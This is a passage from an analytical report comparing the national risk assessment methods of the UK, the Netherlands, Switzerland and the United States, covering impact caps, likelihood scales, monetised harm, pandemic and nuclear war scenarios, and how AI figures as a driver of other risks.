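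A longer period is more useful when a risk is changing or a remedy takes decades. Building a reservoir or replacing a power grid may look poor value if officials count only the first five years of benefits. Five years is often enough for stockpiles and rescue teams, which can be ready sooner. Officials may also reasonably doubt that they can predict hazards over 30 years, although before 2019 the government used a 20-year period to assess wider security risks.

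Other authorities have chosen longer periods. Kohler notes that the European Commission recommends looking at least 25 to 35 years ahead and including any risk whose likely impact exceeds 0.6% of national income, however rare. For the UK, that threshold would be somewhere below £20 billion, well within the register's top cost band. RAND (2024) produced an assessment of global catastrophic risks over 30 years, which the US Congress had ordered in 2022.

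The eruption also weakens the usual explanation for leaving out global disasters, that they are too unlikely. Its likelihood of 1 in 625 a year is 160 times the British minimum. The UK register has an entry for volcanic eruptions, but Boyd and Wilson found no mention in it of an eruption on this scale elsewhere in the world. Officials' choice of scenario and their focus on harm at home explain the omission better than rarity does.

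### A nuclear war scored by its effects on Britain

The register contains one potentially global disaster, nuclear miscalculation. In this scenario, one state misreads another's intentions and launches a nuclear strike, which leads to a limited nuclear conflict between two states that does not involve the UK or its allies. Its impact rating is "significant", the same as for river flooding.

The score is low because, as the Cabinet Office explains, assessors concentrate on harm within the UK even when an event happens abroad. The international dimension covers some wider effects, such as displacement and breaches of international law. But deaths, which push up the score of a British disaster, would mostly happen in other countries in this case and would hardly count.

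A national government can defend this rule because it has a particular duty to its own residents, and a register that counted every death in the world would fill up with foreign wars and famines. But the rule makes the score a poor guide to the size of the disaster. Even for Britain, the rule works only if officials trace the effects that would reach the country through trade, food supplies and the climate.

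Officials once mentioned those effects. The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, an online version of the entry that uses its 2023 title, warns of famine because radioactive fallout and changes in the climate would damage food production. Demand for imported food would rise, and basic foods in the UK would become much more expensive. But the capabilities it lists are radiation monitoring, humanitarian assistance and border staff to handle refugees, none of which concerns the UK's own food supply.

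In the 2025 edition, the UK government removed famine, climate effects and food prices from the entry on a distant nuclear war. It kept the warnings about migration and the effects on British businesses, and added possible tension among people in the UK with ties to the region. The entry is not on that edition's list of changed assessments, and the government says changes outside the list are minor ones that clarify the text, correct drafting errors or bring it up to date. Yet famine was the main way such a war could threaten large numbers of people in Britain. The classified assessment may still include famine, but local planners who rely on the public version would no longer know to consider it.

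The likelihood has also changed. AlterNet reported it as 5% to 25% in the 2023 edition, and the matrix gave the same range in 2025 but 1% to 5% in 2026. The UK Government's guide does not explain the fall or say whether the estimate covers two years or five. A strike launched by mistake does not fit easily into either the malicious or the accidental category.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If there had been a 5% to 25% chance of this scenario in every five-year period since then, the chance of it never happening would be between 1% and 44%. At 1% to 5% per period, that chance would be between 44% and 85%. The lower estimate therefore fits the record better, but the record is weak evidence because few nuclear-armed states were outside the UK's alliances for much of that time, so few pairs of states could have fought such a war.

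The public register contains even less information about a nuclear war that does involve the UK. According to a footnote in the 2025 edition, the government holds a separate scenario, at a higher classification, for a nuclear attack on the UK mainland or its overseas interests. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from comparing what may be the deadliest disaster in the assessment with the other risks.

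### Planning for the response

The government's best defence of the cap is that the register exists mainly to plan responses, and planners work from scenarios rather than scores. They could still use the figure of 820,000 deaths in the 2019 influenza scenario, even though its impact score was capped at five.

Planning needs may also level off as disasters get larger. In UKHSA's influenza scenario, about 335,000 patients need the highest level of critical care, far more than any health service could treat at once. Doubling the number of patients would probably not change how many beds the government buys.

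This is a good argument about hospital beds, but it supports the opposite conclusion for prevention. If a response can help only some of the victims of a very large disaster, stopping the disaster is worth more. Suppose a disease surveillance programme cut the five-year chance of the pandemic by a tenth, from 5% to 4.5%. It would prevent 4,200 expected deaths. The same proportional cut in the chance of the 1,000-death accident would prevent 25. The scores for the two risks differ by one band, so ministers can learn little from them about which programme to fund.

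Very large disasters can also need different capabilities. Rescue teams and mortuaries are useful after many emergencies, but they would not feed a country after harvests had failed around the world. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence against the worst disasters: preventing a catastrophe from starting, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that some people survive it. If each layer had a one in ten chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in a thousand. Halving the failure rate of any one layer would halve the total risk. A register designed around emergency response mostly covers the second layer, but the cheapest improvement may be in prevention or resilience.

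### Probabilities nobody can measure

Another objection is that estimates of very small probabilities are too unreliable to use. Boyd and Wilson themselves give an example. Swiss assessors put the annual chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015, then lowered it to 1 in 1,700 in 2020 after a new mathematical analysis. Later evidence from tree rings suggests that large storms may be more common than scientists thought.

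If a scenario could kill tens of millions of people, an error of that size would change its expected loss by hundreds of thousands of deaths. Ranking by expected loss also favours speculative scenarios, because anyone can propose a disaster that kills everyone, assign it a one-in-a-million chance and argue that it belongs on the list. Registers therefore need some minimum standard of evidence.

But officials already publish very uncertain estimates, such as the one for a digital failure. Doubts about probability are also no reason to cap the impact, since 840,000 deaths are more than 1,001 however uncertain the chance of a pandemic is.

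A rough estimate can also be enough for a decision. The disaster that kills everyone has the same expected loss as the pandemic if its chance is about 0.06% over five years, or 1 in 8,200 a year. To rank the two, officials need only judge whether the disaster's chance is above or below that figure. To rank the disaster below the invented accident, they would have to be confident that its chance was less than about 1 in 1.4 million a year.

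The minimum likelihood for inclusion is a blunt way to keep out speculation because it ignores the size of the harm. A disaster that would kill everyone in the UK would generally be left out if its chance were just below 1 in 100,000 a year, even though its expected loss over five years would be almost 3,450 deaths, about fourteen times that of the accident. A minimum based on expected loss, together with a separate test of the evidence, would take the size of the harm into account and still keep out speculation.

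The UK Government Office for Science's 2011 *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* recommended that government departments make more use of outside experts and learn from near misses. Near misses are particularly useful for studying events with few or no precedents. No state has launched a nuclear war by mistake, but nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms, and analysts can study how close each came to causing a launch.

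*Assessing and Addressing US Health Security Risks* warns that data on rare events are often missing, so a risk assessment should never be the only basis for a decision. It still recommends a national assessment, arguing that a government with one is more likely to identify threats and divide its resources well.

### Separate institutions

It may also be unfair to expect an emergency planning document to cover nuclear winter or supervolcanoes. No single country can prevent a large eruption or a war between two other states, and the officials who organise flood rescues may not be the right people to study these risks.

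Researchers who want governments to take these risks seriously often propose new bodies. In *Future Proof* (2021), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called for a government chief risk officer and an independent institute for extreme risks. Boyd and Wilson (2021) proposed a central body for New Zealand that would anticipate risks, coordinate other agencies, stay out of party politics and answer publicly for its work. Permanent staff at such a body could spend years on risks that departments would otherwise consider briefly between more urgent tasks.

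A separate body would still need to compare its risks with those handled by others, because all of the work is funded from the same budget. It would also need a scale that extends high enough to cover the largest disasters. Boyd and Wilson held a workshop on how a nuclear winter would affect a country outside the war, using the Swiss method, whose categories reach higher than the British ones. They still found the top categories seriously inadequate.

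Countries still need national plans for disasters that also require international action. The UK cannot stop a distant nuclear war or an eruption in Indonesia, but it can decide how much food to store and how to ration it, and work out which crops farmers could still grow in a colder summer. Only a national government can make most of those decisions, and the public register currently contains no scenario on which to base them.

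## The Netherlands and Switzerland: weighted criteria and damage counted in money

The British rating of a risk's overall impact appears to depend mostly on the worst of seven scores. Dutch analysts instead grade each scenario on 18 criteria and combine the grades, while Swiss officials convert each kind of harm into francs and add up the amounts.

### Eighteen criteria in the Netherlands

The Dutch government approved a national security strategy in 2007. It was based on multi-criteria analysis, a family of methods for comparing options that differ in several ways. In *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands*, Wijnmalen and Pruyt (2009) adapted these methods to threats and hazards. *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*, an English guide to the early strategy, adds a stage in which officials analyse the capabilities they need.

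The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts, known by its Dutch initials ANV, now does the assessment. It has seven core members: the public health institute, the research organisation TNO, the think tank Clingendael, an economics consultancy, the two intelligence services and the justice ministry's research centre. Four of the seven are government bodies, so the network is only partly independent. But unlike in the UK, the department in charge of a risk does not grade it.

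ANV wrote more than 60 scenarios under nine themes for its *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022). Experts graded them in early 2022, mostly in online meetings. The whole Dutch government still uses the results as a guide, according to its *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026).

The criteria come from six national interests: territorial security, physical safety, economic security, ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. Physical safety, for example, has three criteria: deaths, serious injuries and chronic illness, and a lack of basic needs. On each criterion, a scenario either does no relevant harm or receives a grade from A to E. Likelihood has five classes too:

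| Class | Impact | Deaths | Cost | Likelihood | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Limited | Under 10 | Under €50 million | Very unlikely | Under 0.05% |
| B | Substantial | 10–100 | €50–500 million | Unlikely | 0.05–0.5% |
| C | Serious | 100–1,000 | €500 million–5 billion | Somewhat likely | 0.5–5% |
| D | Very serious | 1,000–10,000 | €5–50 billion | Likely | 5–50% |
| E | Catastrophic | Over 10,000 | Over €50 billion | Very likely | 50–100% |

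At each boundary between grades, one death counts the same as €5 million of damage. For example, 10 deaths match €50 million, and 10,000 deaths match €50 billion. On the British scales, the implied value of a death doubles at every step.

Some harms, such as damage to democracy, have no natural unit. Experts grade this damage by judging how many of five elements, including the courts and political representation, would be harmed, how badly and for how long. ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022) contains the detailed rules for each criterion.

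In the 2022 sea flood scenario, the water covers the province of Flevoland and part of the northern Netherlands. The flood does harm under many criteria, including territory, casualties, costs and daily life, and experts rated its overall impact catastrophic. They rated it unlikely, an annual chance of between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The previous scenario, which flooded the Randstad, the urban west of the country, was one likelihood class lower. The rating rose because the analysts chose a different place to flood, so the change doesn't show that the sea has become more dangerous.

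The other catastrophic scenario is a pandemic somewhat worse than COVID-19. The Dutch experts put its likelihood at 0.5% to 5% over five years. British officials give 5% to 25% over the same period for an apparently much deadlier scenario, in which more than 1% of the population dies. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because a deadlier pandemic should be less likely than a milder one.

### From eighteen grades to one

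In the original Dutch method, analysts gave each criterion a weight. They also tried several sets of weights, to represent people with different preferences, and ran sensitivity tests. A weighted sum for 18 criteria has the form

impact = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₁₈*v*₁₈

where each *v* is the number that stands for a grade, and the weights *w* add up to one.

The methodology annex to the 2022 assessment does not explain how analysts combine the grades, but the results rule out both taking the worst grade and averaging. According to ANV, one scenario, an attack on a cloud service provider, does the maximum harm to digital infrastructure and has barely any other effects. If the worst grade decided the result, the attack would be rated catastrophic, but only the sea flood and the COVID-like pandemic received that rating. Averaging the grades would make its impact negligible, yet the analysts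 placed it among the nine scenarios that rank highest on impact and likelihood together.

A weighted sum can give a result between these extremes, depending on the numbers behind the letters. Suppose all 18 criteria have equal weight and the cloud attack gets an E on one and nothing on the rest. The conversions in this table are invented:

| Numbers for grades A to E | Weighted sum | Closest overall grade |
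|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.28 | Below A |
| 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | 4.5 | B, substantial |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 556 | D, very serious |

The last row fits the scales for deaths and cost best, because each grade on those scales covers harm ten times as large as the grade below. The result also depends on the weights. If digital infrastructure had half the weight it gets under equal weighting, the sum in the last row would fall to 278, and the attack would be closer to serious than to very serious.

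The network uses these results to make three lists instead of a single ranking: the most likely threats, the most harmful ones and those that are high on both axes. It suggests that governments prepare for the likely threats and try to prevent the most harmful ones, as long as the extra security is worth the cost. The third list can help them set priorities. The network leaves the choice between these approaches to policymakers.

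### Vlek's criticism

Vlek (2013), in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, evaluated the Dutch method stage by stage, with some attention to the British one. He acknowledged that the Dutch method had been worked out thoroughly but doubted that its results were scientifically solid.

Vlek thought analysts combined the criteria too rigidly, mixed different methods of estimating likelihood, and forced very different scenarios into one comparison. He also found too little involvement by the people affected and no clear rule for which risks to accept and which to reduce. He warned that experts might make judgements that belong to politicians, and recommended that outsiders review the main parts of the assessment.

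Pruyt, Wijnmalen and Bökkerink responded in the same journal, *Risk Analysis*, later in 2013 with *What Can We Learn from the Evaluation of the Dutch National Risk Assessment?* Two of them had written the 2009 description of the method.

The 2022 edition at least partly meets the objection about politicians, because the network declines to choose between its three lists. The objection about likelihood still applies. Analysts can rate likelihood by either a percentage or a verbal description, depending on the type of event. If they consider an attack plausible but see no concrete signs of one, they put it in the 0.5% to 5% class. They can put a flood in the same class based on statistics. The two then look equally likely, although nobody has shown that attacks that experts call plausible happen about that often.

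The comparison also goes out of date, as experts finished grading before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. ANV acknowledged that several scenarios had probably become more likely, including the occupation of part of an EU country, but it did not change them because experts would have had to grade them again. The regional safety authority Veiligheidsregio Brabant-Noord summarizes a later national study in *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid juli 2024* (2024), which reports that the risk from most threats has increased.

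### A Swiss price for every kind of harm

The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP) began work on its national assessment, *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland*, in 2008. The latest edition, dated 2025 and published in March 2026, has 44 hazard files, each with its own scenario.

FOCP's *National risk analysis methodology* (2026) explains that officials outline three versions of each hazard: significant, major and extreme. Experts score only the major version. For example, the major earthquake has a magnitude of about 6.5 and does damage up to 80 kilometres away, while the extreme one has a magnitude of about 7.0 and does damage up to 120 kilometres away.

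They do most of this with the Delphi method, a structured way to combine expert opinions. Between 6 and 25 people attend a workshop and write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's. Those with the lowest and highest figures explain their reasoning, everyone can revise their estimate, and the group tries to agree on a value. If it cannot, the organisers take an average.

The experts estimate harm on 12 indicators. Eight are measured in natural units, such as deaths or square kilometres of damaged ecosystem. The other four are violations of Swiss territory, damage to cultural heritage, damage to the country's reputation and loss of public confidence in government. For these, they choose from verbal descriptions, each with a fixed value in francs.

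For the other indicators, the office sets a price per unit, roughly what society would pay to avoid that much harm. It values a death at CHF 7.4 million, up from CHF 6.2 million in the previous edition. The figure for a death comes from research on what people are willing to pay to reduce the risk of accidents and illness. The office values a life-threatening injury at CHF 500,000, a serious one at CHF 50,000 and a minor one at CHF 1,500.

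A day without an essential good such as drinking water costs CHF 500 per person. Electricity is in the next category, at CHF 50, and rail transport is in the lowest, at CHF 5.

The largest Swiss risks are a pandemic and an electricity shortage, according to Swissinfo's *Pandemics, electricity shortages considered biggest risks for Switzerland*. In the major version of the shortage, supply falls by 30%. The authorities restrict or ban some uses of electricity for 12 weeks and cut large consumers' quotas by up to 40%, but there are no uncontrolled power cuts. The office estimated in its 2015 edition that a 30% winter shortage would cause more than CHF 100 billion in damage, according to Swissinfo's *Power shortage, pandemic seen as greatest risks to Switzerland*.

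The table shows how such a total comes about. The prices are the office's own, but the estimates are invented and chosen to give a similar total:

| Indicator | Price (CHF) | Invented estimate | Damage (CHF million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 7.4 million each | 40 | 296 |
| Injuries and illnesses | 500,000 each, weighted by severity | 460 | 230 |
| People needing assistance | 250 per person per day | 200,000 person-days | 50 |
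| Ecosystem damage | 330,000 per km² per year | None | 0 |
| Asset losses and response costs | Counted directly | 2 billion | 2,000 |
| Lost economic output | Counted directly | 90 billion | 90,000 |
| Supply disruptions | 500 per person per day, weighted by importance | 3 million person-days | 1,500 |
| Disrupted public order | 500 per person per day | 1 million person-days | 500 |
| Violation of territory | Fixed value per class | None | 0 |
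| Damage to cultural heritage | Fixed value per class | None | 0 |
| Damage to national reputation | Fixed value per class | Class 3 of 8 | 270 |
| Loss of confidence in government | Fixed value per class | Class 6 of 8 | 8,700 |
| **Total** | | | **103,546** |

The 460 injuries are a weighted total of 200 life-threatening cases, 2,000 serious ones and 20,000 minor ones. The 3 million person-days of disruption represent 30 million person-days without enough electricity, counted at a tenth of the weight given to drinking water.

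Experts also estimate how often the scenario happens, expressed as once in a given number of years. They use models for hazards that have them, such as earthquakes, and otherwise rely on their own judgement. If the shortage happened once in 50 years, its expected loss would be about CHF 2.1 billion a year. An earthquake that happened once in 500 years would have to do ten times as much damage as the shortage to have the same expected loss.

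The office plots damage against frequency on logarithmic axes. Each hazard has a specific value on both axes rather than a place in a broad cell, so readers can calculate its expected loss from the chart. They cannot do this for a risk in the top band of the British matrix.

### Attacks on a diagram of their own

The Swiss office has experts assess how plausible attacks are instead of estimating how often they happen. FOCP's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025* explains that the likelihood of deliberate acts is difficult to determine. The methodology cites Brown and Cox's 2011 paper in support.

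Plausibility is the average of two scores from one to five. The score for intent and ability depends on current intelligence and on similar attacks anywhere in the world. The score for feasibility depends on the equipment, knowledge, people, money and organisation an attack needs. For most scenarios, only the Federal Intelligence Service assesses the intelligence, but the national cyber security centre does so for the cyber attack and the federal police for civil unrest.

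A hypothetical attack that scores four for intent and two for feasibility has an average plausibility of three, or "quite plausible". An easy attack that nobody seems to want to carry out (one for intent, five for feasibility) also scores three. If the scores were probabilities and experts multiplied them, the second attack would come out far less likely, because an attack cannot happen without intent. Experts can agree on an average more easily, but a government cannot use it to estimate how often to expect an attack.

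Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP) plots attacks on a separate diagram, with plausibility on one axis and damage in francs on the other, and warns readers not to compare plausibility with the frequency of accidents. Damage can still be compared, so a minister can see whether a terrorist attack would do more harm than an earthquake, but not which has the larger expected loss.

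The Dutch and the British both put attacks and accidents on one chart. The Dutch estimate the likelihood of both over five years, which avoids the British register's unequal periods but requires experts to predict attackers' intentions further ahead. The Swiss avoid making a doubtful estimate of how likely attacks are, but this means they cannot compare the likelihood of attacks with that of accidents.

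### Judgements in the open

A reader who disagrees with a price in the Swiss analysis can change it and calculate a new total, but nobody outside the British government can do this with Britain's public register. Doubling the Swiss value of a life would add less than 0.3% to the damage in the invented power shortage, because nearly all the harm is lost output. In a pandemic that killed 10,000 people, the same change would add CHF 74 billion.

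The Swiss total also commits the government to weighing deaths against lost output in a way that some people will reject. The CHF 90 billion of lost output in the example counts the same as about 12,000 deaths, so a shortage that killed 40 people could rank as worse than an epidemic that killed 10,000. This may be reasonable, since a deep recession also ruins lives, but it needs a defence. The British and Dutch scales imply similar trade-offs, although the Swiss one is easier to notice and criticise because it puts a price on a death.

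Some of the prices also have better evidence behind them than others. The value of a life comes from published research, but FOCP admits that "there is no scientific basis" for the weights that make drinking water ten times as important as electricity. It says its staff developed them as they applied the method.

The classes defined in words are the least precise part of the method. If mass demonstrations and prolonged strikes damage confidence in the government for several weeks, the loss is in class 6, valued at CHF 8.7 billion. If the damage lasts several months and there are general strikes, the loss is in class 7, valued at CHF 27 billion. The difference of CHF 18.3 billion is equivalent to about 2,500 deaths. Choosing class 7 instead of class 6 would raise the total in the example by almost a fifth, and that choice depends on a guess about how long public anger would last.

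Even an indicator with a natural unit can look more exact than it is. When experts choose a class instead of a number, officials use a value near the middle. For the class of 300 to 1,000 deaths, they use 550, or about CHF 4.1 billion, though the true cost could be anywhere from CHF 2.2 billion to CHF 7.4 billion. The chart's logarithmic axis makes such errors look small, which is appropriate as long as nobody ranks hazards whose points are close together.

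Swiss officials recognise part of this problem and warn that the choice of scenario and the prices may strongly affect the result. For each hazard, they also publish a separate diagram that shows the 12 indicators in classes instead of exact francs. These diagrams may be more useful to planners than the total, because a hazard that mainly injures people needs different preparations from one that mainly destroys buildings. The Dutch network also publishes the grades behind each scenario in its reports on the nine themes.

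In 2025 the Swiss also held workshops to compare all the hazards with one another. Participants could move an estimate by no more than one rating unit. This limit prevents large changes without good evidence, but if a group of experts had been wrong by two units, the workshop could correct only half the error.

People often dread a single disaster with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 accidents that each kill one person. FOCP built this value judgement into KATARISK, an earlier study, by multiplying the expected damage from events by 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100, with larger factors for larger size classes. The ranking could then depend more on these factors than on any estimate of harm. In the 2025 methodology, officials discuss this aversion to large disasters as something to consider when interpreting the results.

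### Whether impact has an upper limit

The Dutch scale is capped like the British one, but its top grade for deaths, E, starts at 10,000 instead of 1,000 and covers every disaster above that. Analysts call some unlikely but very harmful events "wildcards" and discuss them only in words.

The Swiss total has no upper limit in principle. An event that killed all of Switzerland's roughly nine million people would cost about CHF 67 trillion in deaths alone, and officials could extend the axis to fit it. In practice, the limit depends on how experts answer. If they chose the top class for deaths, which covers any number above 10,000, officials would count 17,000 deaths, or about CHF 126 billion. The four verbal indicators have a fixed maximum of CHF 87 billion each.

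The choice of scenario sets a stricter limit, because experts score only the major version of each hazard and the chart therefore omits the most destructive earthquakes and electricity shortages. FOCP excludes them because very high damage from rare, extreme events could strongly influence priorities without helping anyone write an emergency plan. It acknowledges that its results may therefore differ from the total risk from a hazard. This choice of scenario suits emergency planning better than decisions about prevention, although officials could use the same method to estimate the damage from catastrophes in money.

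### Artificial intelligence in the latest editions

The Dutch assessment of 2022 treats AI as a driver of other risks, and none of its 32 threat categories is about AI. ANV lists AI-driven cyber attacks as a latent threat, meaning one that may do serious harm in 10 to 20 years and that analysts describe but do not grade. AI also contributes to one of the nine highest-ranked scenarios, in which Russia uses deepfakes and other tools to inflame Dutch debates about refugees and COVID-19. ANV expected that people without technical skills would soon be able to make convincing deepfakes. It also expected AI to help control the electricity grid, which could give hackers new weaknesses to exploit.

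A separate Dutch analysis, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Amplified threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"), followed in December 2024. It describes how AI could affect each of the national interests used in the risk assessment, with topics including AI in warfare, cyber attackers' use of large language models, and dependence on large technology companies and on the countries that supply AI. AI does not have its own point on the Dutch risk matrix.

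This approach suits a technology that changes many risks at once, but the broad likelihood classes can hide its effect. If AI doubled the five-year chance of a cyber attack from 4% to 8%, the attack would move up a class, but a much larger rise, from 10% to 20%, would leave it in the same class.

Switzerland has no hazard file on AI. For the 2025 edition, officials added files on rockfall, heavy rain with surface runoff, and gas shortages. They removed three others, including one on data centre failure, which they thought had become less critical. FOCP does not discuss AI in its methodology, as a hazard or as a driver of other hazards.

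The rules would allow officials to include AI, because a hazard that has never caused a disaster qualifies if it could cause one and would need a coordinated response from the civil protection services. AI could also change the existing entry for a cyber attack. If it made such an attack easier to carry out and raised the feasibility score from three to five, an attack with an intent score of four would rise from 3.5 to 4.5 on the plausibility index. An AI system that accidentally did serious damage would belong on the diagram for accidents, and experts would have to estimate how many years pass between such events.

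## The United States: from the 2011 risk assessment to a report on global catastrophes

In 2011, American analysts compared national emergencies on six separate kinds of harm because, unlike the Swiss, they decided they could not defend combining them into a single total. In 2022, Congress required another assessment, this time of disasters that could set back civilisation, and in 2025 President Trump ordered a national risk register.

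### Counting every event above a threshold

Presidential Policy Directive 8, of March 2011, required officials to base national preparedness on the threats that pose the greatest risk to the country. To identify these threats, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) carried out the Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA) that year. The department classified most of the results but published a summary in December, *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the department, later compiled a much longer unclassified account, *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015).

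The analysts assessed 23 events: nine natural hazards, four kinds of accident and ten kinds of attack. For most, they set a minimum level of harm or described the event they meant:

| Event | Minimum harm |
|---|---|
| Earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire | Over $100 million in direct losses |
| Accidental food contamination | 100 people in hospital and a response by several states |
| Dam failure | One death |
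| Cyber attack on data | $1 billion in losses |
| Cyber attack on physical infrastructure | One death or $100 million in losses |
| Bombing or armed assault | One death or injury |
| Nuclear terrorism, space weather and some others | None |

The 2011 risk assessment set no minimum threshold for some events because an attack with few victims could still become a national emergency through its psychological effects. It did not treat a dam failure that kills one person as equal to a $100 million flood, though each meets the threshold for its type of event.

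British officials write one demanding scenario for each risk and estimate its likelihood. For hazards with a good historical record, the Americans instead counted all the events above the threshold and estimated their average harm. The American estimate is closer to the total expected loss from a hazard because it includes both mild and severe events.

FEMA lists 45 entries for hurricanes and tropical storms from 1991 to 2010, which caused 1,649 deaths, an average of about 37 per entry. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 accounts for 1,200 of those deaths, and without it the average falls to about 10. An analyst who based the estimate on a typical storm would therefore miss most of the deaths.

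A historical average includes rare disasters only if they happened while someone was keeping records. The hurricane record covers 41 years and the contaminated food record only 11. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 66% chance of being missing from a 41-year record and a 90% chance of being missing from an 11-year one. DHS warned that its estimates might not capture unlikely, very harmful events, particularly accidents.

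The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) had similarly warned about using 50 to 100 years of river measurements to estimate a 1,000-year flood. It noted that analysts can extend such a record with evidence of older floods and data from other sites in the region.

### Six kinds of harm, kept apart

The analysts measured likelihood as the number of events per year, because some events happen more than once a year. They relied mainly on experts, including intelligence officials, to estimate how often attacks would succeed. The experts considered attackers' intentions and abilities but did not give them separate numbers. The analysts did not model how terrorists would respond to new defences.

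They then estimated deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic losses, social displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage. Multiplying frequency by harm gives an expected annual loss for each numerical measure. Experts from the Environmental Protection Agency rated environmental damage on a four-level scale from minimal to high.

For psychological distress, DHS used an index that outside experts had recommended, based on deaths, injuries and the number of people forced from their homes for at least two days. The values in FEMA's data set fit this formula:

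distress = *f* × (5 × deaths + injuries + ½ × people displaced)

The factor *f* is 1.0 for hurricanes and 1.1 for chemical accidents. Hurricane Katrina, with 1,200 deaths, 30,000 injuries and 500,000 people displaced, scores 286,000. Hurricane Frances, which killed 11 people but displaced 5 million in 2004, scores about 2.5 million.

By this index, Frances caused almost nine times as much psychological distress as Katrina, which is hard to believe. The index gives this result because it counts someone who leaves home for two days the same as someone who never returns, a limitation the analysts acknowledged. The experts they consulted also urged caution in using it.

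Every hurricane in the data set has exactly 25 injuries for each death, so the analysts seem to have multiplied the deaths by 25 instead of counting injuries. The injury ranking for hurricanes therefore adds little to the ranking by deaths.

Direct economic losses include physical damage, medical costs and business interruptions. The analysts left out knock-on effects on suppliers and household spending, which are often larger than the direct losses, because they had little time and no widely accepted way to estimate them. For floods and wildfires, they mostly counted damage to property and crops.

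The 2011 risk assessment does not combine its six measures of harm, on the National Research Council's advice. FEMA describes the relative weights of different harms as "subjective value judgments" that may vary with the decision and the person making it. The assessment therefore shows that hurricanes do more economic damage than dam failures, but it does not rank the 23 events overall.

### What the public findings showed

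Among the accidents and natural hazards that the analysts could measure, pandemic influenza had more expected deaths and more expected illnesses than all the others combined. Expected deaths from hurricanes and earthquakes were lower by a factor of a hundred or more.

The scenario was a moderate pandemic in which a quarter of the population falls ill and the death rate among the sick is similar to that of the 1968 influenza pandemic. Such a pandemic happens once every 10 to 60 years and, according to FEMA, would kill hundreds of thousands of Americans.

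These numbers are inconsistent. The same account gives the 1968 death rate as under 0.05%, after correcting an earlier figure of 0.5%. A quarter of the US population in 2011 was about 78 million people, so the corrected rate implies at most about 39,000 deaths, roughly the toll the account gives for an ordinary flu season. The uncorrected rate implies about 390,000, which matches the stated toll. The analysts probably used a rate close to 0.5%, and whoever corrected the description did not change the result.

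The error does not overturn the main finding, as a comparison with hurricanes shows:

| Assumption | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Pandemic kills 390,000, once in 10 years | 39,000 |
| Pandemic kills 390,000, once in 60 years | 6,500 |
| Pandemic kills 39,000, once in 10 years | 3,900 |
| Pandemic kills 39,000, once in 60 years | 650 |
| Hurricanes, average for 1991–2010 | 82 |
| Hurricanes, the same period without Katrina | 22 |

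Even under the most optimistic assumptions, the pandemic's expected deaths are about eight times those from hurricanes. The analysts' scenario did not include a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918, which killed at least 2.5% of those who fell ill. At the scenario's rate of illness, such a pandemic would kill almost 2 million people.

Economic losses were spread much more evenly across hazards. Hurricanes had the highest best estimate, but the estimates for pandemic influenza, earthquakes, floods and foot-and-mouth disease were all within roughly a factor of ten. Foot-and-mouth disease poses almost no danger to people, but a single confirmed case would immediately restrict American meat and livestock exports.

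Only 10 of the 23 events appear in the public comparison. DHS classified the estimates for eight kinds of terrorist attack and lacked the data to compare the other five events: the two kinds of cyber attack, space weather, tsunamis and volcanic eruptions. It could estimate how often large cyber attacks would happen, but not how much harm they would do or how that harm would spread through connected systems.

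The analysts left out chronic problems such as drug trafficking, and suggested adding a failure of the electricity grid later. They also recommended that planners consider diseases other than influenza that could cause a pandemic. But like their British counterparts before COVID-19, they included only one pandemic scenario, for influenza.

### Ranges and single cells

Each event on the American charts has a low, a best and a high estimate of both frequency and harm. The analysts aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten and drew conclusions only from differences that remained despite the uncertainty. They could say with some confidence that pandemic influenza had a higher expected death toll than hurricanes, but they could not reliably rank hurricanes, floods and earthquakes by economic loss.

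On a matrix, officials place every risk in a cell, even when the evidence is too weak to distinguish it from neighbouring risks. Risks in the same cell can also differ greatly. On the British scales for deaths and likelihood, a storm that killed 1,200 people once in 41 years would share a cell with a pandemic that killed 390,000 once in 30 years, although the pandemic's expected deaths per year are over 400 times as high.

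Ranges also help officials decide what to study next. The cost ranges for floods and earthquakes overlap, so officials need better data if a decision depends on which costs more. They already know enough to make a decision that depends on whether influenza kills more people than hurricanes.

But the American ranges measure different things for different hazards. For hazards with a historical record, the analysts based the upper limit of frequency on the largest number of events in one year, and the lower limit on the longest gap between events. There were six hurricane entries in 2004, against an average of just over two a year, so the upper limit for hurricanes reflects how much seasons vary, not uncertainty about the long-term average. For attacks, the limits show how uncertain the experts were.

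Multiplying the two high estimates would also be misleading, because the worst events are rarely the most frequent. If a bad year has six storms and the deadliest storm on record killed 1,200 people, that does not make 7,200 deaths a year a realistic upper limit.

DHS updated its 2011 findings in the *2015 Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015). In 2016 it asked RAND, an American research organisation, for a new national assessment to help with strategic planning. RAND's *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018) describes a method for finding the greatest risks to homeland security and setting priorities among the department's tasks. The report was also a response to the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit body, which had criticised the department's strategic reviews of 2010 and 2014.

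### Congress asks about the end of civilisation

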